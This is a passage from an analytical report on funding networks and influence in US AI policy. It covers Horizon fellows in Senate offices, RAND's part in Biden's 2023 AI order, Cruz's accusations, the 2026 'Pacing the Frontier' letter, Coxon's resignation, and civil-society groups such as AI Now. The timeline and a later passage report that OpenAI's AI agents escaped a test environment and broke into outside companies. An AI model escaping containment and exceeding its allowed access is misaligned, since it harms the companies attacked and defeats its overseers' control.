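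The charge often conflates four things that require different evidence. Grant records are enough to establish shared funding, and people's writings and memberships can establish shared belief. Coalition work, in which groups plan a letter or campaign together, is routine for Washington lobbies, and participants usually acknowledge it. Concealed direction, in which a donor or company secretly decides what supposedly independent people say, is much more serious. Proving it requires evidence of an instruction or a payment tied to a position, or an account from someone who took part.

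### The fellows in the Senate

Politico's first claim was about access to lawmakers. In 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young to lead on AI legislation. Each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Photographs from inside a closed Senate forum that September showed at least two Horizon fellows, from the offices of Heinrich and Rounds. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had proposed licensing for advanced AI together with Senator Josh Hawley, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI.

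The offices did not dispute that the fellows worked there, but most played down their role. Young's spokesperson said his fellow worked mainly on biotechnology and had little to do with AI policy. Heinrich's said senior aides always supervised the fellow and the senator made the decisions. Blumenthal's would not say whether the fellow was helping with the licensing plan, and Rounds's office did not answer. The Senate Commerce Committee had hired its fellow full-time.

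The fellows were close to the people writing AI policy, and at least some of them probably helped write it, but Politico did not identify a provision that a fellow had added or changed. Horizon published the fellows' names, host offices and former employers on its website, where the reporters found some of them. Lazzaro (2023) went further than Politico in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, a Fortune newsletter that summarized the article, writing that the foundation was "covertly" wielding influence. Politico had quoted a critic who called the arrangement "kind of hidden". This is a fair complaint, since few people would think to look up a fellow's funder, but Politico had not shown that anyone concealed the fellows' work.

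Money from other donors had also reached the White House. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters, 2022), an analysis for the Electronic Privacy Information Center, described how Schmidt Futures had indirectly paid the salaries of staff in the White House science office. Schmidt Futures was the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive who was heavily invested in AI companies. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had worked on the Biden administration's blueprint for AI rights, told Politico that the foundation was following "the same playbook".

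### The funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic

The second claim was that the network's money comes from people with a stake in the companies that new rules would cover. The foundation had given OpenAI a grant in 2017, and Dustin Moskovitz had personally invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021. In 2023 one of the foundation's program officers sat on Anthropic's board, and Jason Matheny, by then RAND's chief executive, had just joined the trust that helps oversee the company.

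Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argued that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have an interest. He described the arrangement as the AI industry "inserting its staffers into Congress". That goes further than the evidence, because Horizon was a nonprofit and most of its fellows had not come from AI companies. Levine said the OpenAI money was a grant for safety work and bought no shares. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic into philanthropy, and in 2025 he moved his stake, by then reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026). The transfer removed most of his personal reason to want a higher share price, though his charitable work would still benefit from one.

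The investment's importance depends on whether the rules would help Anthropic, and the two sides make opposite predictions. Raji expected licensing to entrench the leaders, because few companies could afford to comply. Levine expected rules for the most powerful models to burden the companies that build them and leave smaller developers alone. Both could be right about different rules. A license that every developer needs would favor large companies, while a testing requirement that applies only above a very high training cost would fall on them first.

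Leaders of the AI companies disagreed about licensing. Sam Altman of OpenAI had asked Congress for it, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed it in June 2023 because it "looks like picking winners". If the foundation's experts promoted licensing to enrich Anthropic, they were promoting a policy that Clark had publicly opposed.

The Examiner later obtained government documents showing that one member of this network had hired another. While Matheny worked in the Biden White House, between March 2021 and June 2022, he recruited Ben Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, and the government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers bore the cost. Buchanan later helped design limits on exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep in 2025. He told the Examiner that he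 had followed all ethics rules and had "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". Although its article was critical, the Examiner acknowledged that donors often back people who already agree with them.

Critics on the left interpret the same chip policy differently. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) accuses think tanks tied to effective altruism of using their White House access to push a hawkish line on China. The harm it alleges is an arms race, and Anthropic's profits play little part in its argument.

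### RAND and President Biden's AI order

The best evidence that people in the network affected an actual policy concerns RAND. In April 2023 it received $5.5 million from the foundation for research on "potential risks from advanced AI", and in May it received another $10 million for biosecurity. Matheny could decide how to spend both grants. Two later accounts combine them. VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security* puts the total at more than $15 million, while Senator Ted Cruz, in a September 2024 letter from the Senate Commerce Committee, put it at $16 million and said it was all for work on AI risk. By Politico's description, almost two-thirds of the money was for biosecurity, although that includes the danger that AI could help someone build a biological weapon.

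RAND staff were promoting new rules in private that spring. On April 19 Jeff Alstott, a senior RAND scientist who had worked with Matheny in the White House, emailed a detailed plan for AI licensing to several people at the Omidyar Network, a separate group of philanthropies. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. He said it was "not a RAND report" and asked the recipients to keep it and his name off the public internet. RAND confirmed the email to Politico and said Alstott wanted the document kept private because it was unfinished.

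That explanation is plausible, since people often circulate drafts in confidence. But a plan that had reached 40 staffers was finished enough to influence them, and the public could not see who had written it. The email shows that a RAND employee advocated discreetly in the same month as the first grant, but not that the foundation asked for the plan. An advocate secretly following one donor's instructions would also have been careless to send the evidence to a different donor.

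President Biden signed his executive order on AI on October 30, 2023. The dispute about RAND concerns Section 4, which required NIST to develop safety standards. It also required companies to report to the government their training of "dual-use foundation models" and the results of safety tests. These models are very capable general-purpose systems that could pose serious security risks.

A few days before the signing, Matheny told RAND staff that the organization had helped the White House draft the order. Politico obtained a recording of the meeting and reported on it that December. According to Cruz's letter, which relies on that report, Alstott and other RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4. A RAND spokesperson described the work more modestly, as initial recommendations for some provisions. The accounts differ on how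 much RAND contributed, which comparing its drafts with the signed text would settle.

Cruz wrote that the order contains all six recommendations that Alstott had made to a Senate panel on September 19, about six weeks before the signing. This suggests that Alstott influenced the order, but if RAND was already working on it in September, he may have recommended to the Senate what he knew the White House was considering. The order also left out licensing, the proposal that Alstott and Matheny had campaigned for hardest, and required reports instead.

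RAND told Politico in October 2023 that its rules prevent any funder from influencing its analysis and that the year's grants had no bearing on its recommendations. The first claim is hard for outsiders to test. On the second, Matheny and Alstott had both handled technology policy in the Biden White House before joining RAND, so officials had good reason to call them whoever was paying. The grants probably mattered by giving RAND more people and time to work on AI policy. On the available evidence, RAND changed some of the order's wording, and the donor helped fund an organization whose leaders already agreed with the donor. The effect was brief because President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

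### Questions from Congress

Members of both parties had doubts about who would receive federal money for AI safety research. On December 14, 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee wrote to NIST's director about the new federal AI testing center, as Valerie Foushee's office announced in *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence* (2023). They were Republicans Frank Lucas, Mike Collins and Jay Obernolte and Democrats Zoe Lofgren, Haley Stevens and Foushee. NIST planned to fund outside research on AI safety, and Politico reported that RAND was the expected recipient. The members complained that research in the field often cites itself and lacks criticism from other experts, and they wanted NIST to hold any recipient to its usual scientific standards.

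The members made a more careful version of the critics' argument. They worried that a small community of people who fund, cite and recommend one another might mistake agreement for evidence, and that NIST would then give that community's views the government's authority. They did not accuse anyone of taking orders, and they were not hostile to the center itself. Obernolte later sponsored the bill that would write the center into law.

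Cruz went much further in 2024, arguing in his letter to RAND that the AI order would let the government control speech and that RAND had earlier supported censorship through its misinformation research for the Department of Homeland Security. He wrongly called the foundation "the charitable arm of these AI companies", meaning OpenAI and Anthropic, but its money came from Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. He also wrongly described Matheny as a current trustee at Anthropic. Matheny had left the trust in December 2023 to avoid conflicts with RAND's policy work.

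That November, in a letter to Attorney General Merrick Garland, also from the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Cruz argued that a British nonprofit, the Centre for the Governance of AI, should register under the Foreign Agents Registration Act. The law requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign government, organization or other "foreign principal" to disclose it. As evidence, Cruz said that the Centre had commented on federal AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum, sent staff to lobby in Washington and arranged to host a conference in San Francisco with the British government's AI institute. He added that a NIST draft on the misuse of AI cited the Centre several times.

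All of this establishes political activity, and the Centre had disclosed much of it in its annual report. But only an agent, someone who acts for a foreign principal, has to register. Cruz called the Centre the principal, yet concluded that it should register. He could have argued that its American subsidiary or its visiting staff acted as agents for the British parent, but he did not develop that argument. He also gave no evidence that the British government directed or paid for the Centre's lobbying. A spokesperson told Reuters that the Centre was "strictly independent" and would cooperate with the authorities if required (Business Day, *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence*, 2024).

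Cruz also had a stake, since he represents Texas. The Senate Commerce Committee's press release for the letter, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy*, warned that European-style rules would hurt the state's technology industry.

Cruz and the critics quoted in Politico also disagreed about what the network wants. Cruz saw a left-wing program concerned with inequality, bias and disinformation, while Raji and Venkatasubramanian objected that the network was drawing attention away from those problems. Cruz feared that its policies would let China win, but Jacobin warned that they would start an arms race with China. These accusations cannot all be true of one donor's agenda, and some of the critics seem to have guessed at the money's purpose after tracing it correctly.

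### Sacks and the charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI czar, directed the accusation at a company, Anthropic, rather than at the donors. He wrote on X that it was running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve a private interest instead of the public one. Sacks was responding to an essay in which Clark described his fear of what AI might become. He also blamed Anthropic for a wave of state AI bills that he said was hurting start-ups.

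Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that start-ups were among the company's most important customers. He pointed out that the California law Anthropic had supported exempts developers with annual revenue below $500 million. That is a good answer to the claim about start-ups, but Anthropic could still benefit from the law in other ways. A company that already tests its models thoroughly may welcome a law that makes its large rivals do the same.

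Sacks's theory also holds only if Anthropic's warnings are insincere, or at least timed and worded for profit. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, objects that AI companies discourage employees from discussing the danger. If fear were a marketing plan, he argues, worried employees would not have to resign to speak. The argument has some force, but it doesn't fit well with summer 2026, when more than a thousand employees, including Amodei, signed a public warning.

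The evidence that Sacks himself influenced a decision on AI policy is stronger than anything he had offered against Anthropic. In May 2026, after he had left the job of AI czar, he and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played a key part in persuading Trump not to sign an executive order on AI, according to *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026). Both men were wealthy and had interests in the industry.

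### "Pacing the Frontier"

The most sweeping version of the charge appeared in October 2026, when the Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, alleged that effective altruists had carried out a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a slowdown in AI development. The newspaper connected several events from that summer.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses that its AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into outside companies |
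| July 28 | Employees of AI companies publish the "Pacing the Frontier" letter |
| August 26 | Two research nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, publish an investigation of the break-in |
| September 8 | Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic with a public warning |
| September 12 | Amodei publishes an essay calling for a slower pace |

The letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The Review says that the signers called on the government to slow AI development down, but they wanted only the ability to do so if it became necessary. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that some had doubts even about that. Danny Sawyer of Google called deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly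 harmful, but signed because he preferred a plan to a panicked response in a crisis.

Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped to arrange the letter, and the campaign openly credited them. The Review connects both to effective altruism. It reports that Page Hedley, one of Guidelight's leaders, spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, a group that advises donors. It also reports that Encode's funders include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, both linked to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. These links are evidence of shared beliefs and shared funding, which, together with the organizers' open role, fit the description of a coalition.

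Some of the Review's other evidence is weaker. It counts an account on the Effective Altruism Forum as a sign of belonging to the network, though anyone can open one. It says that Tallinn leads the Future of Life Institute, but he is one of several co-founders and does not run it. It also leaves out that Hedley and Steven Adler, Guidelight's other leader, had both worked at OpenAI, so they would know how to reach people inside AI companies without a donor's help.

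The signatures are also hard to attribute to philanthropy. The letter's website lists 1,171 employees, among them Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google. They worked for competing companies that paid them far more than any nonprofit could. A critic can still argue that the leading companies would gain from a slowdown that preserved their lead, and OpenAI and Anthropic told CNN that they supported the idea of a slowdown (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*). But that argument concerns the companies' interests, while the Review's accusation is against donors.

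A security breach explains the timing more simply than a plan does. OpenAI's agents had broken into at least two companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that OpenAI had paused training because of it. An event like that would make many worried people speak up in the same weeks, whether or not they had talked to one another. The organizers may well have started earlier, since a week is a short time to gather more than a thousand names. The letter's statement doesn't mention the break-in and bases its case on the prospect of AI systems automating AI research. If the campaign was already under way, the organizers were ready when public attention arrived, which is a normal aim of campaigning.

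The Review's method would also support unfounded claims about the Review itself. Sacks edited the Review as a student, and he made a similar argument about Coxon's resignation weeks before the Review did. A writer who treated every such link as coordination could present the article as part of a campaign by Sacks, though the link is no evidence that he had anything to do with the article.

### Coxon's resignation

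Critics have found something that Coxon did not disclose, and it concerns the publicity around him. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X at 8:04 p.m. on September 8 that he had left Anthropic, and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". The Wall Street Journal had published an interview with him 18 minutes earlier, so he had arranged it in advance, as people with an announcement commonly do.

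Nathan Calvin of Encode, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, all well-known advocates, had shared the post within 15 minutes. The conservative outlet Townhall reported in *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) that a program officer at Coefficient Giving was the 14th person to share it. Sacks concluded on his podcast that the post had spread through an existing advocacy network. Coxon's own account largely supports that conclusion. In the Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, Coxon said that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety. Those people quickly amplified what he said.

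Some of them have financial ties. *Follow the Power*, by the newsletter writer amuse, lists 2025 grant recommendations from the Survival and Flourishing Fund of $516,000 for Encode and more than $2 million for the AI Futures Project. Tallinn, who finances the fund, also led Anthropic's 2021 investment round. The writer sides with Sacks but concedes that no document shows Tallinn directing a post. Townhall adds that Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship in 2022 from Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures. Coxon's worries seem to predate the scholarship, because he had read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a book about the dangers of advanced AI, while still at school. He spent years helping to build models at OpenAI and continued even when a friend urged him to stop, which would be odd if donors were preparing him as a spokesman.

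There is also no obvious financial motive. Coxon told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that he quit two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

When the Fox News host Bret Baier asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on coming forward, Coxon answered, "Not at all." Pirate Wires, a technology publication, later reported that a communications firm called DEY. Ideas + Influence had been working with him on media appearances, citing two people familiar with the matter and an email in which the firm tried to book him for an interview on September 9. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* adds that the firm has advised prominent figures in AI safety, but also Timnit Gebru, a leading researcher on present harms from AI. It also reports that neither Coxon nor the firm immediately responded to Pirate Wires.

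If the report is right, Coxon's answer to Baier was misleading, and viewers had reason to want to know about the firm. But a firm that books interviews does not necessarily choose the message, and Coxon had already published his warning by September 9. Connecting the publicity to a donor would require showing who hired the firm and whether the client influenced what Coxon said.

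## Civil-rights, labor and consumer groups in AI policy

Civil-society groups object to the safety-oriented groups' priorities, and would do so even if every fellow's funding were public. Congress has time for few hearings on AI, agencies have few posts for AI advisers, and donors have limited budgets, so whatever goes to preventing human extinction is unavailable for work on discrimination, surveillance and bad working conditions. Some people who hold this view also worked in government under President Biden, advising the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and writing AI policy at the White House.

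### The present-harms objection

The argument became prominent in 2023, when warnings about extinction made front-page news. In an editorial that June, *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch called for attention to known problems instead, such as biased outputs and the loss of privacy. Others stress labor. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru told TIME that talk of sentient machines helps hide the technology's dependence on poorly paid workers, many of them in poorer countries.

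Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher at the University of California, Los Angeles, applied the argument to government in the interview *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* (Hendrix, 2024). Ahmed said that policymakers who invite people to discuss speculative risks lose time they could spend on problems that already have testable solutions. Ahmed considered AI that helps someone build a biological weapon a speculative risk, because instructions have been online for decades and a weapon still has to be physically made. Speculative and real harms were easier to tell apart in 2024 than after the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026.

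AI companies' safety frameworks set out which model abilities would trigger extra precautions. Most cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of human control but have no trigger for a model that puts Black users at a disadvantage in housing or employment, according to *Whose Safety?*, a study by Silva (2026) with Serena Oduro of the research institute Data & Society. Silva names Nvidia and Cohere as exceptions.

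Some of the figures used to support the objection are doubtful. Jacob Metcalf, also of Data & Society, told Hendrix that nonprofits tied to effective altruism spend $10 million a year on congressional fellowships. In 2024, Horizon spent only about half that on all its work, and most of its placements seem to have been outside Congress.

### Ahmed and colleagues on the safety community

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), Ahmed and four colleagues studied how the small, close-knit AI safety community had begun to influence the media and policy. They chose the subject in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving heavily to causes linked to effective altruism. The paper examines four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasts about AI, safety research, and prize competitions.

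They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, the distant future and extinction risk now form an "epistemic community", a group with common values and ways of deciding what counts as knowledge. They illustrate this with an imaginary student who joins a campus club, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, finds the forums, chooses a career in reducing AI risk and takes a job building language models, while still reading safety papers on the forums at night. Each activity supplies people or ideas to the others. Members then spread into companies, universities and policy organizations, so the community does not depend on any one donor. Bankman-Fried's fund collapsed within a year, but the community kept growing.

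Ahmed and colleagues also argue that the community's moral convictions and factual claims have fused, so outsiders need to understand the convictions to judge the claims. That is useful advice for a Senate aide reading a forecast of catastrophe. But a study of this kind describes how a community works and cannot measure how much the community has changed policy.

The label is not an accusation in itself, either. Scholars have applied it to the nuclear scientists who helped shape the 1972 treaty on missile defenses. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020), written at a Cambridge center that studies existential risk, used it for everyone who campaigned on AI, including the safety centers and the AI Now Institute, a leading critic of the technology industry.

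Ahmed and colleagues deliberately left other communities out, so they could not say whether safety researchers are unusually insular. Roytburg and Miller (2025) compared safety and ethics researchers in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapping co-authorship at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with at least two papers, 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations were with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' were with other ethics researchers. Only 5% of the papers account for more than 85% of the links between the two groups.

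Ahmed's more serious charge in the interview was that members sometimes advise one another on forums not to mention a project's ties to effective altruism. If a policy group follows that advice, officials cannot take its background into account. Some on the safety side accept part of the criticism. *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, published by Transformer, which shares a main funder with much of the field, suggests that safety researchers may have lost some of academia's strengths by building their own institutions.

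### Gebru and Torres on the movement's roots

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a harsher argument. Google forced Gebru out in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, and she then founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Torres spent ten years in the movement the two now criticize, working on AI safety. In a 2024 paper, they group seven schools of thought under the acronym TESCREAL. The seven include effective altruism; transhumanism, which seeks to enhance human beings through technology; and longtermism, which gives great weight to people who may live in the far future.

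Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, journalists' investigations of money and organizations, and histories of eugenics, the attempt to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. Jaiswal (2025) summarizes their paper in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. In their account, twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the later schools grew out of it or share many of its members. Gebru and Torres argue that these schools inherited a preoccupation with IQ and the belief that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do almost any mental task, will bring either paradise or doom. These beliefs would explain why people both race to build AGI and fear it. Gebru and Torres also argue that calling the project "safety" lets companies release harmful products while presenting themselves as humanity's guardians.

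Part of Gebru and Torres's argument does not depend on their historical claims about eugenics. Engineers can test a system built to detect one disease because they know what it is for, but nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything. Gebru and Torres therefore want developers to build AI for defined purposes.

The claim about ancestry is weaker as a guide to policy. *Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that safety researchers call it unfair. Some outsiders agree that it conflates separate ideas. Whether a model could help someone attack a power grid does not depend on what the person who raised the alarm thinks about IQ. The label also covers people who want opposite laws. Jaiswal's list of those who hold such views or share the vision behind them includes both Dustin Moskovitz, who funds much of the safety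 movement, and the investor Marc Andreessen. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares Andreessen's manifesto with a text from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety group. Andreessen treats regulation as an enemy of progress, while the institute wants governments to halt AI development or strictly control it.

### Does one worry crowd out another?

Most replies from the safety side start from the idea that people can care about both kinds of harm. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the same Cambridge center, asks in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why anyone should have to choose. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) addresses the objection more carefully, separating claims that critics tend to make together, such as that talk of extinction attracts investment to AI companies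 and that it lets their executives dominate the policy debate. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk. The paper finds no evidence that the warnings caused the investment boom and gives the success of ChatGPT as a simpler explanation. In response to the claim about executives, it points out that many academics and public figures with nothing to sell signed the same warnings.

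*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the idea on the public. In three online experiments in 2024, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI catastrophes, present harms or benefits, or read no headlines, and then rated different dangers. Headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, but did not consistently lower their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In the second experiment, however, readers of the catastrophe headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In every group, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe.

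Zvi Mowshowitz, in the post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, took the experiments as proof that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". That goes too far, because a committee chair with one open hearing date has to choose between topics, whereas a survey respondent can raise both ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people humanize AI, makes the same distinction. It treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

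Counts of research papers come closer to testing institutions. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, overtaking ethics papers for the first time. Ethics papers also rose, from 318 to 1,213, and their share of all papers stayed roughly the same. So safety research did not shrink ethics research, though ethics research might have grown faster without the competition. The safety papers are also less about extinction than either side might expect. Interpretability (the study of how models work inside), attempts to break models' safeguards, and training methods account for 72% of them, while only 28 papers deal with biological weapons, deception by AI, dangerous capabilities or methods of controlling AI.

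Silva's other counts support the critics. In their abstracts, only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers, and none of the safety papers mentions Black communities. Some of this gap arises because the study classifies most work on bias as ethics. To account for that, Silva separately checked the words researchers use for racial harm and found that 3 of 254 papers on race describe it in the language of safety.

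President Biden's executive order of October 2023 is the clearest example of a single policy that covered both agendas. It contained the reporting rules for advanced models that RAND had helped to draft, as well as sections on civil rights and workers. Staff time is harder to trace, and nobody has published a count of hearings or agency posts by type of harm.

### AI Now at the Federal Trade Commission

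Advocates focused on AI's present harms were working in government before most of Horizon's fellows arrived. In November 2021 Lina Khan, the FTC's chair, appointed three people from AI Now as advisers on AI. They were Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the institute who had helped organize the 2018 walkout by Google employees; Amba Kak, who directed its global policy work; and Sarah Myers West, a researcher there.

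The three joined the FTC as advisers. Unlike the federal AI testing center, the FTC can take companies to court. During their time there, the agency warned Congress in June 2022 against relying on AI to remove harmful material from the internet. In August it took the first step toward a rule on commercial surveillance, asking the public about discrimination by algorithms, among other things. Both actions fit AI Now's views closely.

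The advisers' own effect is harder to establish. Khan had criticized large technology companies for years before she hired anyone from AI Now. The FTC had also used one of its strongest remedies in January 2021, ten months before the appointments, when it made the photo app Everalbum delete algorithms built with improperly obtained data. The FTC never finished the surveillance rule.

All three had left by the end of 2022. Whittaker became president of the messaging service Signal, while Kak and West returned to run AI Now, which continued to publish recommendations for regulators. These moves are a revolving door in the same sense as a fellow's move from a safety group to a Senate office and back. The AI Now advisers differed from placed fellows because the FTC's chair chose them and publicly named them.

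### The Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights

The other group worked in the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In January 2021, Biden named Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who studies race and technology, to the new post of deputy director for science and society. Her team included Rashida Richardson, a former director of policy research at AI Now, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Sorelle Friedler, two computer scientists who had helped start the field of algorithmic fairness.

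In October 2022, after a year of public consultation, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy published the nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. It sets out five protections: safe and effective systems, freedom from discrimination by algorithms, data privacy, notice and explanation, and access to a human who can reconsider a decision.

Much of this came from earlier work by civil-society groups. In 2014 a coalition that included the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP called for fair automated decisions and more personal control over data. In 2018 AI Now proposed that public agencies assess an automated system before they buy it, tell the public about it, let outside researchers examine it, and give people a way to challenge its decisions. These similarities could be coincidence, since some of the ideas are old principles of administrative law. But the White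 House team could have learned of AI Now's proposals from Richardson, who had led policy research there.

In his 2023 executive order on AI, Biden told the White House budget office to write rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, and listed practices "derived from" the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and a NIST framework. The budget office issued the rules in March 2024. Agencies had to meet them by December of that year or stop using any AI that affected people's rights or safety, unless they obtained a waiver or an extension. The rules did not cover private companies or national-security systems.

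President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and his administration took the Blueprint off the White House website. In April 2025 the budget office replaced the 2024 rules but kept much of their content.

| Protection | Rules of March 2024 | Rules of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and impact assessment before use | Required | Kept |
| Continued monitoring | Required | Kept |
| Checks for unequal effects on different groups | Required where rights are at stake | Dropped as a separate duty, though assessments still cover civil rights |
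| Notice to people whom a decision harms | Required where rights are at stake | Dropped |
| Human review or appeal | Required where rights are at stake | Kept |
| Choice to opt out in favor of a human | Required where practicable | Dropped |
| Public lists of AI uses and a chief AI officer | Required | Kept |

Under a president who had rejected the Blueprint, agencies still had to assess AI before using it, an idea AI Now had published in 2018. The 2025 rules refer to "high-impact" AI and public trust and omit the earlier language of equity.

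The administration ordered a review of Khan-era FTC cases that might burden AI companies. In December 2025 the FTC canceled its 2024 order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake customer reviews.

### Criticism from industry and Republicans

Business groups and Republicans accused these officials of bringing an advocate's agenda into a public post, which is much the same allegation that critics of Horizon make. Amazon and Facebook had asked Khan in mid-2021 to withdraw from cases about them, arguing that her earlier work showed she had prejudged them. She refused, and a federal judge later rejected Facebook's argument. Khan then hired three more well-known critics of the industry, which gave her opponents another example. Her opponents described the advisers' views fairly, but a president may choose regulators who want stricter enforcement, and advisers do not decide cases.

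The US Chamber of Commerce warned that lawmakers could use the Blueprint to justify rules that would make American companies less competitive. In January 2023 two House Republican committee chairmen, Frank Lucas and James Comer, questioned the science office about it. They argued that the Blueprint sent companies mixed messages, because Congress had already told NIST to write a framework for managing AI risk and the two documents defined AI differently. Their point about who should set standards was reasonable. Lucas was also consistent, since he signed the letter that December about NIST's plans to fund research on AI safety.

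Later criticism was more ideological. In their 2024 platform, Republicans said Biden's order imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. Trump's replacement order called for systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas", and in July 2025 he ordered agencies not to buy what he called "woke" AI. These critics see a test for racial disparities as itself a political demand, while the civil-society groups see it as a way to check whether a product works for everyone.

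### Money and common causes in 2026

Civil-society groups have long said they have far less money than the safety side, though Bristow and colleagues note that some safety researchers dispute this. Large foundations have since committed more. In November 2023, ten of them promised over $200 million for AI that serves the public interest. In October 2025, the MacArthur Foundation and the Omidyar Network led another group of ten, including Ford, Mellon and Mozilla, in starting Humanity AI, which is to spend $500 million over five years. That is about $100 million a year, but it also covers education and the arts, so only part can go to policy groups in Washington. Critics' questions about Coefficient Giving also apply to these foundations, though ten funders are less likely than one to have a single view.

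The two camps already cooperate where a policy serves both. Groups from both signed the April 2026 letter for a larger NIST budget and have campaigned against federal preemption of state AI laws. Both generally want outside scrutiny of AI companies and legal duties rather than voluntary commitments. Each also has technical work the other can use. Roytburg and Miller point out that methods for seeing inside a model could help explain why a loan was refused as well as detect deception.

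Public opinion gives safety-oriented groups another reason to talk about present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested campaign messages on 1,063 people and found that warnings about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilize people, while warnings about extinction did worst in every demographic group. A safety group that campaigns on chatbots and children may be sincere, but it also has a tactical motive, and its partners may wonder how long it will keep working with them once it has won the law it wanted most.

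The camps still disagree about what "safety" includes. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) considers the simplest definition of the field, any effort to prevent or reduce harm from AI, and finds that it conflicts with how many safety researchers and organizations talk. The definition affects what the government measures. A consumer group that lobbies for a bigger budget for the federal AI testing center is asking for more tests of dangers, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, that are mostly not its main concern.

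## The view that AI companies have the most influence

Some observers think that safety-oriented and civil-society groups, which compete with each other for hearings and posts, have little influence compared with the companies that build AI. Industry pays most of the lobbyists who work on AI. AI lobbying was a record $130 million business in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026). The companies also know more about their own systems than officials can find out without their help.

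The AI Now Institute, which supplied three of Lina Khan's advisers at the FTC, holds that AI companies have the most influence. Its evidence includes the agreements that the federal AI testing center signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. It says companies had persuaded the government to let "industry-centered expertise" lead the way.

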